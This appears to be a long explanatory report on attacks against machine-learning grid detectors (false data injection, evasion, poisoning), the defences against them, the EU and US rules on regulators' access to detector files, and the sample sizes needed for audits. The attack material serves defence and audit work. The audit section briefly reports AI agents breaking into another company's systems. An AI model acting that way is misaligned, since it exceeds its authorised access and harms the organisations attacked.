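In the toy grid, a perfectly hidden attack must change the three readings by c, c and 2c. If the company protects the third meter, 2c must be zero, so no perfectly hidden attack is possible. The same holds for larger grids in the linear model if the protected meters alone can determine every unknown. This takes at least one meter per unknown, or 299 of the 1,122 meters on the 300-point test grid. An attacker could still hide small changes within the normal measurement noise.

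Protecting a meter usually means giving it a cryptographic key, which it uses to attach a code to each reading. The control centre can then tell if someone has altered the reading on the way. A company can replace a stolen key, so the defence no longer depends on a fixed secret. The code doesn't help if the attacker tampers with the sensor before the meter adds it.

Combining detectors also makes attacks harder to hide. Suppose two detectors make independent errors and an alert from either one counts. If each misses 20% of attacks, together they miss only 4%. However, false alarms also increase. If each detector wrongly flags 5% of normal events, the combined rate is 1 − 0.95², or almost 10%.

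A capable attacker will look for attacks that both detectors miss, so the detectors' errors won't be independent. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Matrix-Completion-Based False Data Injection Attacks Against Machine Learning Detectors*, designed false data to pass a residual test and fit the recent history that a learned detector relies on. The attacker needed a model of the grid and, in the main experiments, 200 earlier sets of readings.

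On a grid with 14 connection points, a neural network caught 52% to 78% of ordinary false data but only 12% to 20% of the new attacks, even though the new attacks distorted the estimate more. Another detector got worse at catching the new attacks as its training set grew, because they looked like the additional normal records.

It is probably better to combine detectors that read different kinds of data. A physical detector can catch altered values that a network detector would miss if it read only message headers. To evade both, an attacker would have to avoid suspicious connections and produce plausible readings, which takes two kinds of knowledge. None of these experiments measured how much harder that is.

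### Moving target defence

In a moving target defence, the company keeps changing something the attacker needs to know. On a grid, it can install devices that adjust the impedance of selected lines, which changes H. An attacker who still uses the old H will produce readings that no longer agree with one another.

Suppose the company running the toy grid adjusts a line so that the third meter reads 2.4x instead of 2x. An attacker who doesn't know this adds 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4 as before. The estimate moves from 1 to about 1.18, and the residual is about 0.04 instead of zero, still well below the alarm threshold of 0.24. Because the residual grows in proportion to the attack, with no measurement noise the attacker could roughly double the estimate before triggering the alarm.

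Liu, Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested this defence against their own attack. They put the devices on nine lines of the 14-point grid and randomly changed each line's setting by up to 20% before every estimate. The residual test then caught 61% of the smallest attacks and all of the larger ones. This is a good result for the defence, because small attacks also do less damage.

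However, the attacker in the test always used the original line settings. The researchers consider this realistic because working out the current settings from the readings takes a long time. Earlier work they cite puts it at more than 500 sets of readings, even on a grid with four connection points. But an intruder in the control centre could copy the current settings from the state estimation software, which needs them to run, and an attack that used them would again leave no residual. Changing the settings after a leak restores the protection only if the intruder has lost access.

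The defence also costs more than a software update because the company has to buy and maintain the devices. Adjusting them changes how power flows through the grid. The random adjustments also disrupt the historical patterns in the readings, which hinders the attacker but could cause a learned detector to raise more false alarms. The experiment used only the residual test, so it doesn't show how large that effect would be.

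A company could instead change the detector, by retraining it often or switching at random among several models. The Vanderbilt figures suggest that this helps while the attacker's knowledge is out of date, but much less once that knowledge is current. Models trained on the same data also tend to make similar mistakes, so an attack on one may work on its replacement.

### Pseudo-feature padding

In *Pseudo-Feature Padding*, Riya, Hoque and colleagues (2026) propose adding made-up inputs to a detector's real ones. For each set of readings, their software finds the least important features, draws random values that resemble them, and gives the detector the real and random values together. It draws new values each time, so an attacker can't predict the exact input.

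They tested several defences on simulated grids with 14, 30, 118 and 300 connection points, using 1,000 attacks designed to evade a neural network.

| Defence | Attacks caught across the four grids |
| --- | --- |
| None | 30–40% |
| Distillation, which trains a second network to imitate the first | 40–48% |
| Adversarial training | 59–64% |
| Padding with zeros | 93–95% |
| Padding with random pseudo-features | 92–96% |

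The computational overhead was low. Training took 35 seconds instead of 10, the network had three times as many parameters, and each decision took 0.9 milliseconds instead of 0.8. The paper reports little loss of ordinary accuracy but gives no separate false-alarm rate.

Padding with zeros worked about as well as random padding, so randomness can't account for most of the gain. The attacker knew the network and its training data but didn't know about the padding. Both kinds of padding probably worked because the attacker had prepared for a different detector.

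An attacker who knew about the padding might do much better. The random values contain no information about whether an attack is under way, and training teaches the network to give the right answer whatever those values are. The attacker could generate similar values and look for an attack that succeeds with most of them. Riya and colleagues leave such adaptive attacks to future work, though they expect the defence to hold.

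Their mathematical argument doesn't support that expectation. They model padding as extra columns in H and conclude that attacks hidden from the old residual test would generally become visible. But the enlarged matrix can still produce every list of changes that the old one could, with a weight of zero on the new columns, so any attack that was perfectly hidden before would remain hidden. The reference list also contains placeholder authors such as "Author, A. and Collaborator, B.", which is another reason to wait for an independent test.

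### If the design becomes known

The table sorts the defences by the secret they depend on and gives the best available evidence on what happens when an attacker knows the design.

| Defence | What has to stay secret | Against an attacker who knows the design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training | Nothing | Partly works: 39% of new attacks correctly classified in the Vanderbilt test |
| Residual test combined with a learned detector | Nothing by design, but a secret grid layout helps | Weak: a neural network caught 12–20% of attacks designed to pass both |
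| Residual test with enough protected meters | Meter keys (replaceable) | No perfectly hidden attack in the linear model |
| Moving target defence | Current line settings (replaceable) | Caught 61–100% of attacks that used old settings; fails if the attacker has the current ones |
| Random padding | Random values (replaceable) by design, but the test also hid the padding itself | Untested |
| Residual test alone | Grid layout (fixed) | Fails if the attacker also controls enough meters, as the 2009 proof showed |
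| Padding with zeros | The padding itself (fixed) | Untested; Riya and colleagues expect an informed attacker to exploit it |

Protecting meters is the best-supported defense because its effectiveness follows from the mathematics and doesn't depend on the attacker's skill. But it works only against false data injection.

### Poisoning and retraining

A well-defended model can still fail if an attacker corrupts what it learns from, as in the Karlsruhe experiment on Siemens controllers.

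Grid detectors are especially exposed because many learn what is normal from recordings of the live network. If an intruder is already present, the detector may learn to treat the intruder's activity as normal. At the smaller Polish heat plant, the first scans took place 11 days before the turbine stopped, so a detector that retrained every night would have had several chances to learn to treat them as normal.

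The first protection is a record of where the data came from, including the device, the time, and everyone who handled the file. The company can also store a cryptographic hash of each file, a short value that changes if anyone alters the contents. A hash can reveal later tampering, but not readings that were already false when the meter sent them.

Waiting before training on new data gives investigators time to find an intruder. A month's delay would have kept the Polish scans out of the training set until after the attack. Liu, Wu and colleagues note that the intruders behind the 2015 attack in Ukraine had spent more than six months preparing, so a month would not always be enough. But a longer delay leaves the detector further behind changes in the grid.

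Before replacing the old model, engineers should run it and the new one on a fixed set of normal records and staged attacks kept out of training. They need to compare the miss rate for each type of attack, because overall accuracy can hide a targeted change, as it did in one of the Karlsruhe poisoning tests. The set also has to be fairly large, because a new model that catches all of 300 independent test attacks could still have a true miss rate of about 1%.

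Never retraining a detector is also risky. Routine changes, such as new equipment or a different grid layout, can make the data drift away from what the model was trained on, and the model then loses accuracy. A rise in false alarms is often the first sign. Engineers should find the cause before they retrain, because an attacker can also produce unusual data and may want the model to be trained on it.

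If an update goes wrong, the company needs to be able to return to an earlier version. It should keep the old model together with its thresholds, data-preparation code and assumed grid layout, because an old model with a new threshold could behave like neither version. The grid may also have changed since, so engineers should test the old model on recent data before relying on it.

### Supplier access and signed updates

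Suppliers often train the model, deliver updates and log in to fix faults, so someone who breaks into a supplier may reach many grid companies at once. A grid company can reduce this risk by giving supplier staff individual accounts that work only during agreed maintenance, recording what they do, and keeping the detector's training data off the supplier's general office network.

Signing updates protects them from tampering during delivery. The supplier signs each update with a private key, and the company's equipment checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has changed the file. The signature should cover the thresholds and data-preparation code as well as the model, since raising a threshold can make a detector miss attacks even if its weights are unchanged.

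The signing method can be public, because only the private key has to stay secret and the supplier can replace that key. But a valid signature shows only that the holder of the key approved the file. A supplier can unknowingly sign a poisoned model, and an attacker may try to reinstall an old, validly signed version with a known weakness. The equipment should therefore reject older versions unless someone at the grid company authorises a rollback.

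### Keeping a failed detector from causing physical harm

No defence removes the chance that a detector will miss an attack, raise a false alarm or fall under an intruder's control. The grid should stay safe in all of these cases.

Protective relays are the most important safeguard. A relay measures current and voltage at the equipment and opens a circuit breaker when it detects a dangerous fault, without waiting for the control centre. To be independent of the detector, a relay needs its own measurements, and the detector must not be able to change its settings. Some modern relays receive measurements over a network, and Khaw and colleagues showed that false data on such a network could make a relay trip. A relay offers little independent protection if it reads the same corrupted data as the detector.

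One-way data links stop a compromised detector from becoming a route into the grid's controls. In a hardware version, often called a data diode, the sending side has a light transmitter and the receiving side has only a light sensor, so no data can travel back. The detector can sit outside the control network and read copies of the traffic. An intruder who took over the detector could steal data and suppress alerts but could not use the link to send commands.

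This arrangement prevents the detector from disconnecting lines or blocking connections by itself, because those commands would need a return path. A company that wants automatic action has to accept a return path and limit what the detector can do with it, for example by allowing it to disconnect only certain lines, one at a time. A fixed limit enforced by separate equipment is safer than one that relies on state estimation, which the attacker may have corrupted.

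A one-way link also can't stop a false alert from misleading a person. Before cutting power, an operator should compare the alert with a measurement that reached the control room by another route, or call someone at the substation. Staff must be able to run the grid without the detector, or without any automation, as crews in Ukraine did after the 2015 attack.

### What CISA and its allies ask for

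CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers many of these measures. Nine agencies from seven countries published this voluntary guidance on 3 December 2025. It asks operators to consider whether an established tool would be enough before they buy AI. That advice is more credible because two of its contributors, Darktrace and Nozomi Networks, sell detection products.

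An operator that decides to use an AI detector should first test it away from live equipment, keep an inventory of AI components, and log their inputs and outputs. It should define a known good state and set minimum performance levels below which it will switch back to a system without AI. It should also compare the expected number of false alarms with the number of real events, since most alerts may be false when attacks are rare. Incident plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI.

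The agencies want people involved in decisions that actively control equipment, and they warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to work without it. They conclude that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They prefer links to other networks that push data out without giving the AI permanent access, and they recommend one-way transfer for data going to business networks.

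The guidance reaches suppliers mainly through the contracts it urges operators to negotiate. Operators should ask them to:

- explain what AI the product contains, list its software components, and identify where the models run;
- report any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action;
- follow an explicit policy on how they store and use the operator's data, including for training;
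- say whether the product can run on site without a constant internet connection;
- let the operator switch AI features off.

The agencies also warn that collecting operational data in one place creates a risk, because attackers could use it to plan more precise physical damage. They give priority to protecting network diagrams, equipment lists and safety documents, which stay useful to an attacker for years. Readings such as voltage normally lose value faster, but a model trained on them may preserve some of the information for longer.

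This warning conflicts with the technical case for combining many sources in one detector. A company can reduce the conflict by training and running models at each site, which the computers in Sandia's New Mexico test could allow, or by sending out only the features that a central detector needs. Both options lose some information, and a detector at one site may miss an attack that is visible only across several. If the company pools the data, it should set a deletion date and protect the trained model even after deleting the records.

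The guidance is more useful for deciding who is responsible than for judging whether a detector is good enough. It names poisoning as a threat but gives no test for it, and it sets no maximum miss rate. It also recommends continually updating models with new operational data but doesn't explain how to keep an intruder's activity out of that data.

### The unfinished NIST profiles

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is developing two documents that could fill some of these gaps. They are what NIST calls profiles, which adapt its general risk frameworks to a particular use.

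The more relevant one for grids is at an early stage. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note dated 7 April, outlines plans to cover resistance to adversarial attacks, rigorous testing, and systems that fail safely. One of its examples is plant-monitoring AI that engineers have hardened against adversarial inputs and monitor for conditions outside its tested range. The note contains no detailed requirements. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last modified on 30 September 2026, still listed only the concept note, and no later draft appears to have come out by early December.

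The Cyber AI Profile is further along. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) published a preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, in December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. A grid detector falls under the first two because it needs protection and is itself a defensive tool.

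NIST (2026) held a working session on 28 April to help prepare the next draft, and ExecutiveGov reported that the agency planned to publish a full public draft during 2026. That draft does not appear to be out yet, and the project page gives the status as "Reviewing Comments". The page is now titled NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* because the agency has begun to write "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI".

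A newer NIST draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), defines terms and classifies mitigations and attacks on machine learning, including poisoning and evasion. It concentrates on AI agents, was released on 9 November, and is open for comment until 18 December. The draft does not replace either profile. A grid company could use its terms in a contract, but would still have to choose its own tests and pass marks.

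## What supervisors may demand to see, and the rules that protect it

To check a detector, a supervisor has to ask for some of the files that would most help an attacker. European Union and United States law both allow this, but they differ in how deeply supervisors can look and what they must do with the files afterwards.

Suppose the false-data detector described earlier counts as high-risk under the AI Act and missed an attack. The market surveillance authority writes to the provider to find out whether the detector complied with the Act. Such a request is hypothetical for now because the requirements the authority would check don't start until 2 December 2027, although the Act's rules on access and confidentiality already apply. Many detectors sold before that date are exempt from the requirements.

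### The first request

The European Commission's *Article 74* requires the provider to give the authority full access to the detector's documentation and to the training, validation and testing data used to develop it. The authority can ask only for what is relevant and necessary to its tasks, but it doesn't have to try anything else first.

The first request can therefore cover several of the most sensitive parts of a detector. The technical documentation must describe the detector's design, training methods and cybersecurity measures, and include signed test reports, which may list attacks the detector missed. The training data may contain years of measurements from a real grid.

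The Act protects source code more strictly than any of this, although source code alone is usually less useful to an attacker than training data. Lawmakers seem to have been more concerned about commercial secrets than sabotage. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou (2025), in *Market surveillance and control of AI systems in the Union market*, a legal commentary on Article 74, report that critics of these access powers warned during the legislative process that access might undermine intellectual property, that the data might no longer exist, and that keeping it could conflict with data protection law.

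The second objection is a real problem for grid data. Providers must keep technical documentation for 10 years after a system goes on the market, but that duty does not cover the data sets. If a grid company deletes its pooled measurements for security reasons, its supplier may have no data to show the authority. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the fixed test set that engineers use to compare model versions, though the authority could not use it to check for poisoned training data.

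The data need not leave the provider's servers. Article 74 allows remote access, such as through a programming interface, "where appropriate and subject to security safeguards". A provider can propose this but has no right under the text to insist on it, and Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou note that the Act doesn't define when remote access is appropriate.

The authority also has the general powers that EU law gives product inspectors. Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 (EUR-Lex, 2024) lets authorities demand technical data in any format and take copies. They can also inspect premises unannounced, buy products under a false identity and reverse-engineer them. Article 74 allows them to do the inspections and reverse-engineering remotely. Opening a new connection to a detector in a control centre could create a security risk, so it would be safer for an inspector to examine a separate copy.

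If the authority issues a formal order, it must state its exact grounds and normally give the provider at least 10 working days to respond. The provider can use this time to suggest a safer way of supplying the same evidence. It should not leave out embarrassing information, because the AI Act allows fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

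The grid company may not know about the request, because under Article 74 it goes to the provider. A grid company that supplied training data should therefore have a contract that requires the provider to tell it about such requests whenever the law allows.

### Source code and model weights

The authority may see the source code only if it makes a reasoned request and meets two conditions. The code must be necessary to assess whether the detector meets the Act's requirements, and checks based on the provider's data and documentation must have been exhausted or proved insufficient. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou stress that both conditions must be met and criticise the Act for giving no examples.

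For example, a detector might miss almost every altered value in the authority's tests, even though its documentation lists the values inside messages among its inputs. The model may have learned to ignore the values, or a programming error may remove them before they reach the model. If further tests can't distinguish between these explanations, the authority has a good case for seeing the code. It would not have a good case if it only wanted to measure the miss rate, because it could do that by running the detector on test data.

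Model weights don't clearly fall under either of Article 74's access powers. They are produced from the training data but aren't part of it, and they aren't source code in the ordinary sense because a training program calculates them. The technical documentation must describe the model but need not include the weights file.

Elsewhere in the Act, the European Commission's *Annex VII* lets notified bodies, the outside assessors that check some high-risk systems before sale, ask to examine a trained model and its parameters, which include the weights. They can do so only if this is necessary and all other reasonable means have failed. This procedure doesn't apply to providers of grid detectors, who assess their own systems. Article 74 has no similar wording, which could suggest that lawmakers did not want market surveillance authorities to have the weights.

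However, the general inspection law probably lets an authority obtain the detector's weights, because it covers data on the technical aspects of a product and, where necessary, embedded software. Article 74 expressly preserves these powers. An authority could also buy a copy of the detector and extract the weights itself. The law remains unsettled on this point, and Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou found that national courts had not yet referred any question about the general law to the EU's Court of Justice.

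If this reading is right, the weights have less legal protection than the source code, because an authority could demand them without showing that other checks had failed. For security, the weights should have more protection, because they are usually more useful to an attacker. An authority could correct this without a change in the law by voluntarily following the Annex VII test and asking for the weights only as a last resort.

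### What Article 78 requires of the authority

Article 78 governs what happens to the information. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78*, an unofficial copy of the provision, authorities have three main duties:

- They may request only data that is "strictly necessary" to assess the risk and exercise their powers.
- They must have adequate and effective cybersecurity measures to protect what they receive.
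- They must delete the data as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it.

Everyone else involved in applying the Act, including outside experts, must also respect confidentiality. They must protect trade secrets, source code, and public and national security, among other interests. Public and national security matter most for a grid detector, since a leak could harm people who have no stake in the provider's business.

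These duties are sensible but vague. Article 78 doesn't specify security measures, such as encryption or a computer with no internet connection. It also doesn't set a deletion date. An authority may need evidence until a court case ends, and national law may require it to keep official records for longer. It is also unclear whether the duty to delete "data collected" covers the authority's own report, which might describe attacks the detector missed.

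Article 78 has a stricter rule for law-enforcement, immigration and asylum authorities that provide their own high-risk systems for biometrics, law enforcement or migration. The technical documentation must stay on their premises, and only market surveillance authority staff with the right security clearance may see it or a copy of it. The rule does not cover grid operators or their suppliers, even if a leak of their documentation could help someone cause a blackout.

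Grid companies also have no right to be consulted. Article 78 requires authorities to consult certain deployers before disclosing confidential information that the authorities have exchanged with one another, if disclosure would jeopardise public and national security. These deployers are again law-enforcement, border, immigration and asylum bodies. A grid company must instead rely on the authority's general duty to protect security interests.

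### Which authority supervises, and which register lists the detector

National authorities supervise high-risk grid detectors, even where the Commission would supervise a similar system in another industry. The European Union's July amendments to Article 75 gave the Commission's AI Office exclusive power over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a large language model, or on one from another company in the same group. But the amendments exclude the critical infrastructure systems in point 2 of Annex III from this power.

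The amendments explain the exceptions only in general terms. National authorities should remain responsible in certain cases, "in particular where there is specific sectoral supervision". Electricity fits this description because energy regulators and cybersecurity authorities already oversee grid companies in each country. These national bodies are also more likely than a central office to know how a particular grid works.

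The exception does not affect a detector based on an autoencoder or a random forest, which the AI Office would not have supervised anyway. It would matter if an AI company sold a high-risk grid detector built on its own language model. The national authority would then supervise the detector, and the Commission would supervise the underlying model.

Classification can also determine who supervises a system. If the same AI company sold a network monitor that was not a safety component, the monitor would fall outside point 2 and the AI Office would supervise it. The amendments expressly let the AI Office order companies to provide access to their systems, explain them and retain relevant data. The monitor's provider would face a supervisor with more explicit powers but fewer duties to enforce.

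Registration is divided in a similar way. The Act sets up an EU database of high-risk systems, and most of its contents are public under *Article 71*. But *Article 49* requires critical infrastructure systems to be registered at national level instead. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* about the database confirm that this applies to safety components in the electricity supply, and direct providers to their national authorities. The July amendments did not change this.

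Article 49 does not specify what a national register must contain or whether the public can see it. This avoids a single European list of systems that protect power grids, but it may also leave researchers and customers with no way to find out which products count as high-risk.

The exclusion seems to have a gap. A provider can accept that its detector falls within Annex III but claim the exemption for narrow or preparatory work. Article 49(2) requires that provider to register the detector in the EU database, with no exception for critical infrastructure. An exempted grid detector could therefore appear in a public database while a more sensitive one stayed in a national register. The harm would probably be small, because the entry would give the product's name, intended purpose and claimed exemption, and the provider need not name its customers. The July amendments also removed the summary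 of the provider's reasons and the list of countries where the product is available from the entry.

A provider that concludes its network monitor is not a safety component at all doesn't need this exemption and has nothing to register.

### Inspecting detectors outside the high-risk class

The cybersecurity exclusion removes many network monitors from the high-risk class, but supervisors can still inspect them. The AI Act lets market surveillance authorities act against any AI system that presents a risk. Three other EU laws are more likely to lead to routine checks.

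NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, applies to the grid company. It classes large electricity companies as essential, which allows national authorities to carry out on-site inspections and random checks, order security audits, scan systems, and demand data and documents. For medium-sized electricity companies, authorities normally need some evidence that the company has breached the directive first. NIS2 requires companies to assess how well their security measures work, so an inspector could reasonably ask for a network monitor's miss rate.

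The company might not know how accurate its monitor is. If the monitor isn't high-risk, the AI Act doesn't require the supplier to measure or report accuracy, and NIS2 doesn't give the inspector the access to the supplier's training data that the AI Act would. The company should ask for test results before it buys the monitor, while it still has some bargaining power.

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to the product's maker. Authorities can make a reasoned request for the data and internal documents they need to assess how the maker designed and built the product and how it handles vulnerabilities. An inspector could find out whether the maker signs its updates or has ignored a known software flaw. Under the enforcement rules, reproduced in *CHAPTER V* by the law firm Hannes Snellman, these authorities must have staff with the necessary cybersecurity skills. Most of the law's duties start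 on 11 December 2027.

The electricity sector also has its own network code on the cybersecurity of cross-border electricity flows, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1366* (2024). Enlit World's *Europe’s network code on cybersecurity published* reports that each member state had to designate a responsible authority by 13 December 2024. That authority identifies the organisations whose failure would have a high or critical impact on cross-border electricity. These organisations can include grid companies, power producers, important technology suppliers and firms that run security monitoring for others.

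The code requires these organisations to monitor their networks for anomalies and intrusions, which is the closest match to what a network monitor does. Those in the critical group must be able to demonstrate their security controls to the authority, for example through an inspection or an independent audit. The code may also apply directly to an outside monitoring company, which a NIS2 inspection of the grid company would not.

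Together, these laws let supervisors find out whether a company has a network monitor, whether the monitor's software is secure and whether the company responds to its alerts. They give supervisors much weaker tools for investigating the model itself, for example to check whether someone poisoned its training data.

### Audits and protected information in the United States

In the United States, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces security standards for the high-voltage grid. It is a non-profit supervised by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). NERC's regional organisations audit transmission operators at least every three years and other companies according to risk. Auditors can ask for procedures, settings and logs, and can interview staff. But NERC has authority only over companies that own, operate or use the grid, so an auditor can't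 order an ordinary software supplier to hand over its source code or weights.

Auditors will be able to check companies against CIP-015, the standard on monitoring traffic inside control networks. A company must decide which network data to collect, have a method of detecting anomalous activity, and evaluate what it finds. It must keep data about an anomaly at least until it has dealt with the anomaly, and protect monitoring data from unauthorised deletion or alteration. The standard doesn't set a maximum miss rate, so a company could have all the required procedures and still use a poor detector.

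CIP-011 covers confidentiality and requires companies to identify and protect information that someone could use to break into or threaten important grid control systems. NERC's examples include network layouts, collections of network addresses and non-public security information about monitoring systems. A detector's thresholds and feature list would probably qualify. Records of voltage and current might not, because they describe the grid rather than its computers, even though an attacker could use them to train a surrogate model.

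The definition leaves out individual items that are harmless on their own, such as the name of a device. Companies can therefore share routine information more easily, but they still have to notice when several harmless items become dangerous together. CIP-011 also requires companies to prevent anyone from recovering protected information from equipment that they reuse or throw away. It sets no limit on how long they may keep the information.

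Companies can upload audit evidence to NERC's Secure Evidence Locker, which encrypts it and keeps no backups. A company can also run its own locker and let auditors view the files there. This second option is similar to the on-premises rule that the AI Act applies only to police and immigration authorities.

A separate federal rule protects information that reaches FERC or another federal agency. FERC and the Department of Energy can designate it as critical energy or electric infrastructure information if it could help someone plan an attack. Federal agencies then can't release it under the Freedom of Information Act, and state and local authorities can't release it under their own public-records laws. The designation lasts up to five years, and officials can renew it. An outsider with a legitimate need, such as a researcher, can still ask FERC for access and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

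For a high-risk detector, EU law gives supervisors much better access to evidence about the model than the American rules do. The American rules are more precise about information that could endanger the grid, but they are less useful for finding out how many attacks a detector misses, because auditors mostly see only what the grid company has.

### Whether Article 78 sets too high a bar

Some lawyers think Article 78 protects companies too much. In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, Gauci argues that regulators must show they strictly need information, a standard the Act doesn't define, while a company can obstruct them just by claiming a trade secret. Regulators might then have to go to court to see the relevant files. Gauci also objects that the Act has no procedure for settling such disputes and doesn't distinguish properly between publishing a secret and showing it to a regulator in confidence.

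Much of this criticism does not fit the text. The words "strictly necessary" limit what an authority may request, but they don't let a provider refuse a justified request because the answer contains a trade secret. Article 78 sets rules for how authorities must treat the trade secrets they obtain, including source code, so it already provides for a form of confidential disclosure. Gauci also quotes Article 78 as requiring that confidentiality "must not prevent or hinder effective enforcement", but the provision doesn't contain those words. It does something similar by listing effective inspections, investigations and audits among the interests that confidentiality must protect.

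A court ruling that Gauci cites also suggests that a detector's provider would have trouble arguing that its own claim of secrecy was final. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a company that had cited trade secrets when it refused to explain an automated credit assessment. The court held that an authority or a court, rather than the company, must weigh the competing interests. The case concerned data protection law, so it doesn't settle how the AI Act works.

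Gauci's argument about procedure is stronger. The AI Act sets no deadline for resolving a disagreement over what is strictly necessary. An authority may also struggle to explain why it needs a file it has never seen. Article 74's conditions for access to source code create the greatest risk of delay, since a provider could always suggest one more test before agreeing that other checks had been exhausted.

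Some of Gauci's proposed remedies would suit grid detectors well. Under one, companies would have 30 days to justify a claim of confidentiality. If they failed to do so, the authority would automatically get access in a secure environment. Gauci also recommends secure facilities where qualified experts could examine algorithms. These measures would speed up inspections without making the information public.

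Gauci's proposed presumption in favour of disclosure is reasonable if it applies only to confidential access by a competent authority. Encouraging wider circulation would be dangerous in the case of a detector, because a leak would mainly harm electricity customers rather than the provider.

### How copies multiply

The opposite worry is that Article 78 allows too many copies. Micklitz and Sartor (2024), in *Compliance and Enforcement in the AIA through AI*, describe an "overwhelming number" of national and European authorities that must produce, supply and circulate information under the Act. They see this as a reason to use AI to manage the flow, but it is also a reason to circulate less information about a grid detector.

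If a supplier sells the same detector in 10 countries, and each national authority takes a copy of the documentation and gives one to each of two outside experts, there are 30 copies outside the supplier's control. If each had an independent 1% chance of leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. The 1% figure is illustrative, and leaks wouldn't be fully independent if several experts used the same cloud service. But the risk grows with each copy, and the least secure holder may account for most of it.

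Under the general inspection law, an authority that can't get certain information itself can send a reasoned request to its counterpart in another country, which must within 30 days supply the information it considers relevant. The counterpart can refuse if the request doesn't show why the information is necessary, or if answering would substantially impair its own work. The danger of a leak is not a ground for refusal, although the duty of confidentiality still applies.

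The July amendments also let bodies that enforce fundamental rights obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority if they need it for their work. This could matter for a detector trained on household electricity use, which can reveal when people are at home, but it will seldom matter for one that monitors substation traffic.

Authorities can also issue warnings, a right that Article 78 preserves. If a widely used detector had a serious flaw, its customers would need to know. A detailed public warning would also reveal the flaw to attackers, so the authority should first contact the affected companies privately.

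Deletion is a weak safeguard against the spread of copies, because an authority may not know about every backup or forwarded file. Making fewer copies is better. Remote access to the provider's data and NERC's use of company-run lockers both reduce copying, but an inspector who relies on a company-run system must be able to confirm that the files there are complete.

The table summarises the main routes. The AI Act sets the clearest duty to delete data, but the authority judges when it no longer needs the data.

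| Who | What they may see | Where they hold or view it | When they must delete it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act market surveillance authority | Documentation and data sets of a high-risk detector; source code as a last resort; probably weights | At the authority, or on the provider's servers by remote access | As soon as the authority no longer needs it |
| Market surveillance authority in another EU country | Information relevant to its own investigation | At the receiving authority | Same rule |
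| NIS2 authority | The grid company's security data, documents and audit results | At the authority or the company | No date in the directive; national law may set one |
| Cyber Resilience Act authority | The maker's data and internal documents on design, production and vulnerabilities | At the authority or the maker | No fixed date |
| Electricity code authority | Evidence of the organisation's security controls | At the authority, an auditor or the organisation | No fixed date |
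| NERC's regional auditors | The grid company's procedures, settings and logs | In NERC's evidence locker or the company's own | Depends on NERC's retention policy |
| FERC and other US federal agencies | Infrastructure information that they request or receive | At the agency | No fixed date; protected status lasts up to five years and is renewable |
| The public | Basic entries for exempted detectors; entries for high-risk ones only if the national register is public | In the EU database or a national register | No fixed date |

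## Auditing a detector without handing over its code and data

An inspector with the legal right to copy a detector's files may not need them, because many important claims are about what the detector does. Auditors can check those claims by running the detector in an environment that hides its files from them. The auditor might be a supervisor, a consultant working for the grid company, or a laboratory that both the company and its supplier trust.

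### Six forms of access

The table compares six forms of access. The last two use secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs. A secure enclave is a hardware-protected computing environment that can process data while hiding it from the machine's operator. A zero-knowledge proof shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The costs are rough judgements for a small detector.

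| Access | What it can establish | What it can't establish | What could leak | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documents only | What the detector reads, and how the supplier says it trained and tested it | That the documents are accurate | Their contents, including known weaknesses | Days of reading |
| Black-box testing | Miss rate and false-alarm rate on the auditor's samples | Performance against an attacker who adapts | Verdicts, which can help someone copy the model | Days to weeks, mostly spent making realistic attacks |
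| Testing with explanations or gradients | Resistance to attacks tailored to the model, and which inputs it relies on | That no better attack exists | Often enough to copy the model | Weeks of specialist work |
| Supervised code review on site | Whether the code matches the documents | The miss rate, or what the model has learned | Whatever reviewers remember or write down | Weeks, plus travel and a supervised room |
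| Secure enclave | That a particular model got a particular result on a particular test | That the test was a good one | The model and test data, if someone breaks the enclave | Modest computing, considerable engineering |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The same, or a mathematical property of the model, without trusting special hardware | Anything outside the exact statement proved | The result, and often the model's architecture | Seconds to days of computing, and scarce expertise |

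Documentation alone can sometimes show that a detector is inadequate. If a false-data detector's documentation lists only message headers as inputs, the detector can't check for altered readings inside the messages, and the auditor can stop there.

An auditor who works on site may still have limited access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. A grid company that offers an "on-site audit" should therefore say what the auditor may run, read and publish.

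### How many test attacks are enough

Suppose a detector misses a share m of one kind of attack, and the auditor tests it on n independent examples. The probability that it catches all of them is

(1 − m)ⁿ

With m = 1% and n = 299, the probability of passing by luck is 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 4.95%. A detector that misses 1% or more of attacks would therefore pass less than 5% of the time. If the auditor sees no misses, the miss rate for that kind of attack is below 1% with 95% confidence. This requires at least 299 examples, because with 298 the probability is just over 5%.

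The number of examples needed is roughly 3 divided by the limit on the miss rate. A 5% limit requires 59 examples, and a 0.1% limit requires 2,995.

A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass this test only about 22% of the time, because it would have to catch all 299 attacks. The auditor can instead allow one miss in 473 examples, which gives the same confidence. But the auditor has to choose the rule before the test, because adding examples after each miss until the detector passes would make a detector that exceeds the limit more likely to pass by chance.

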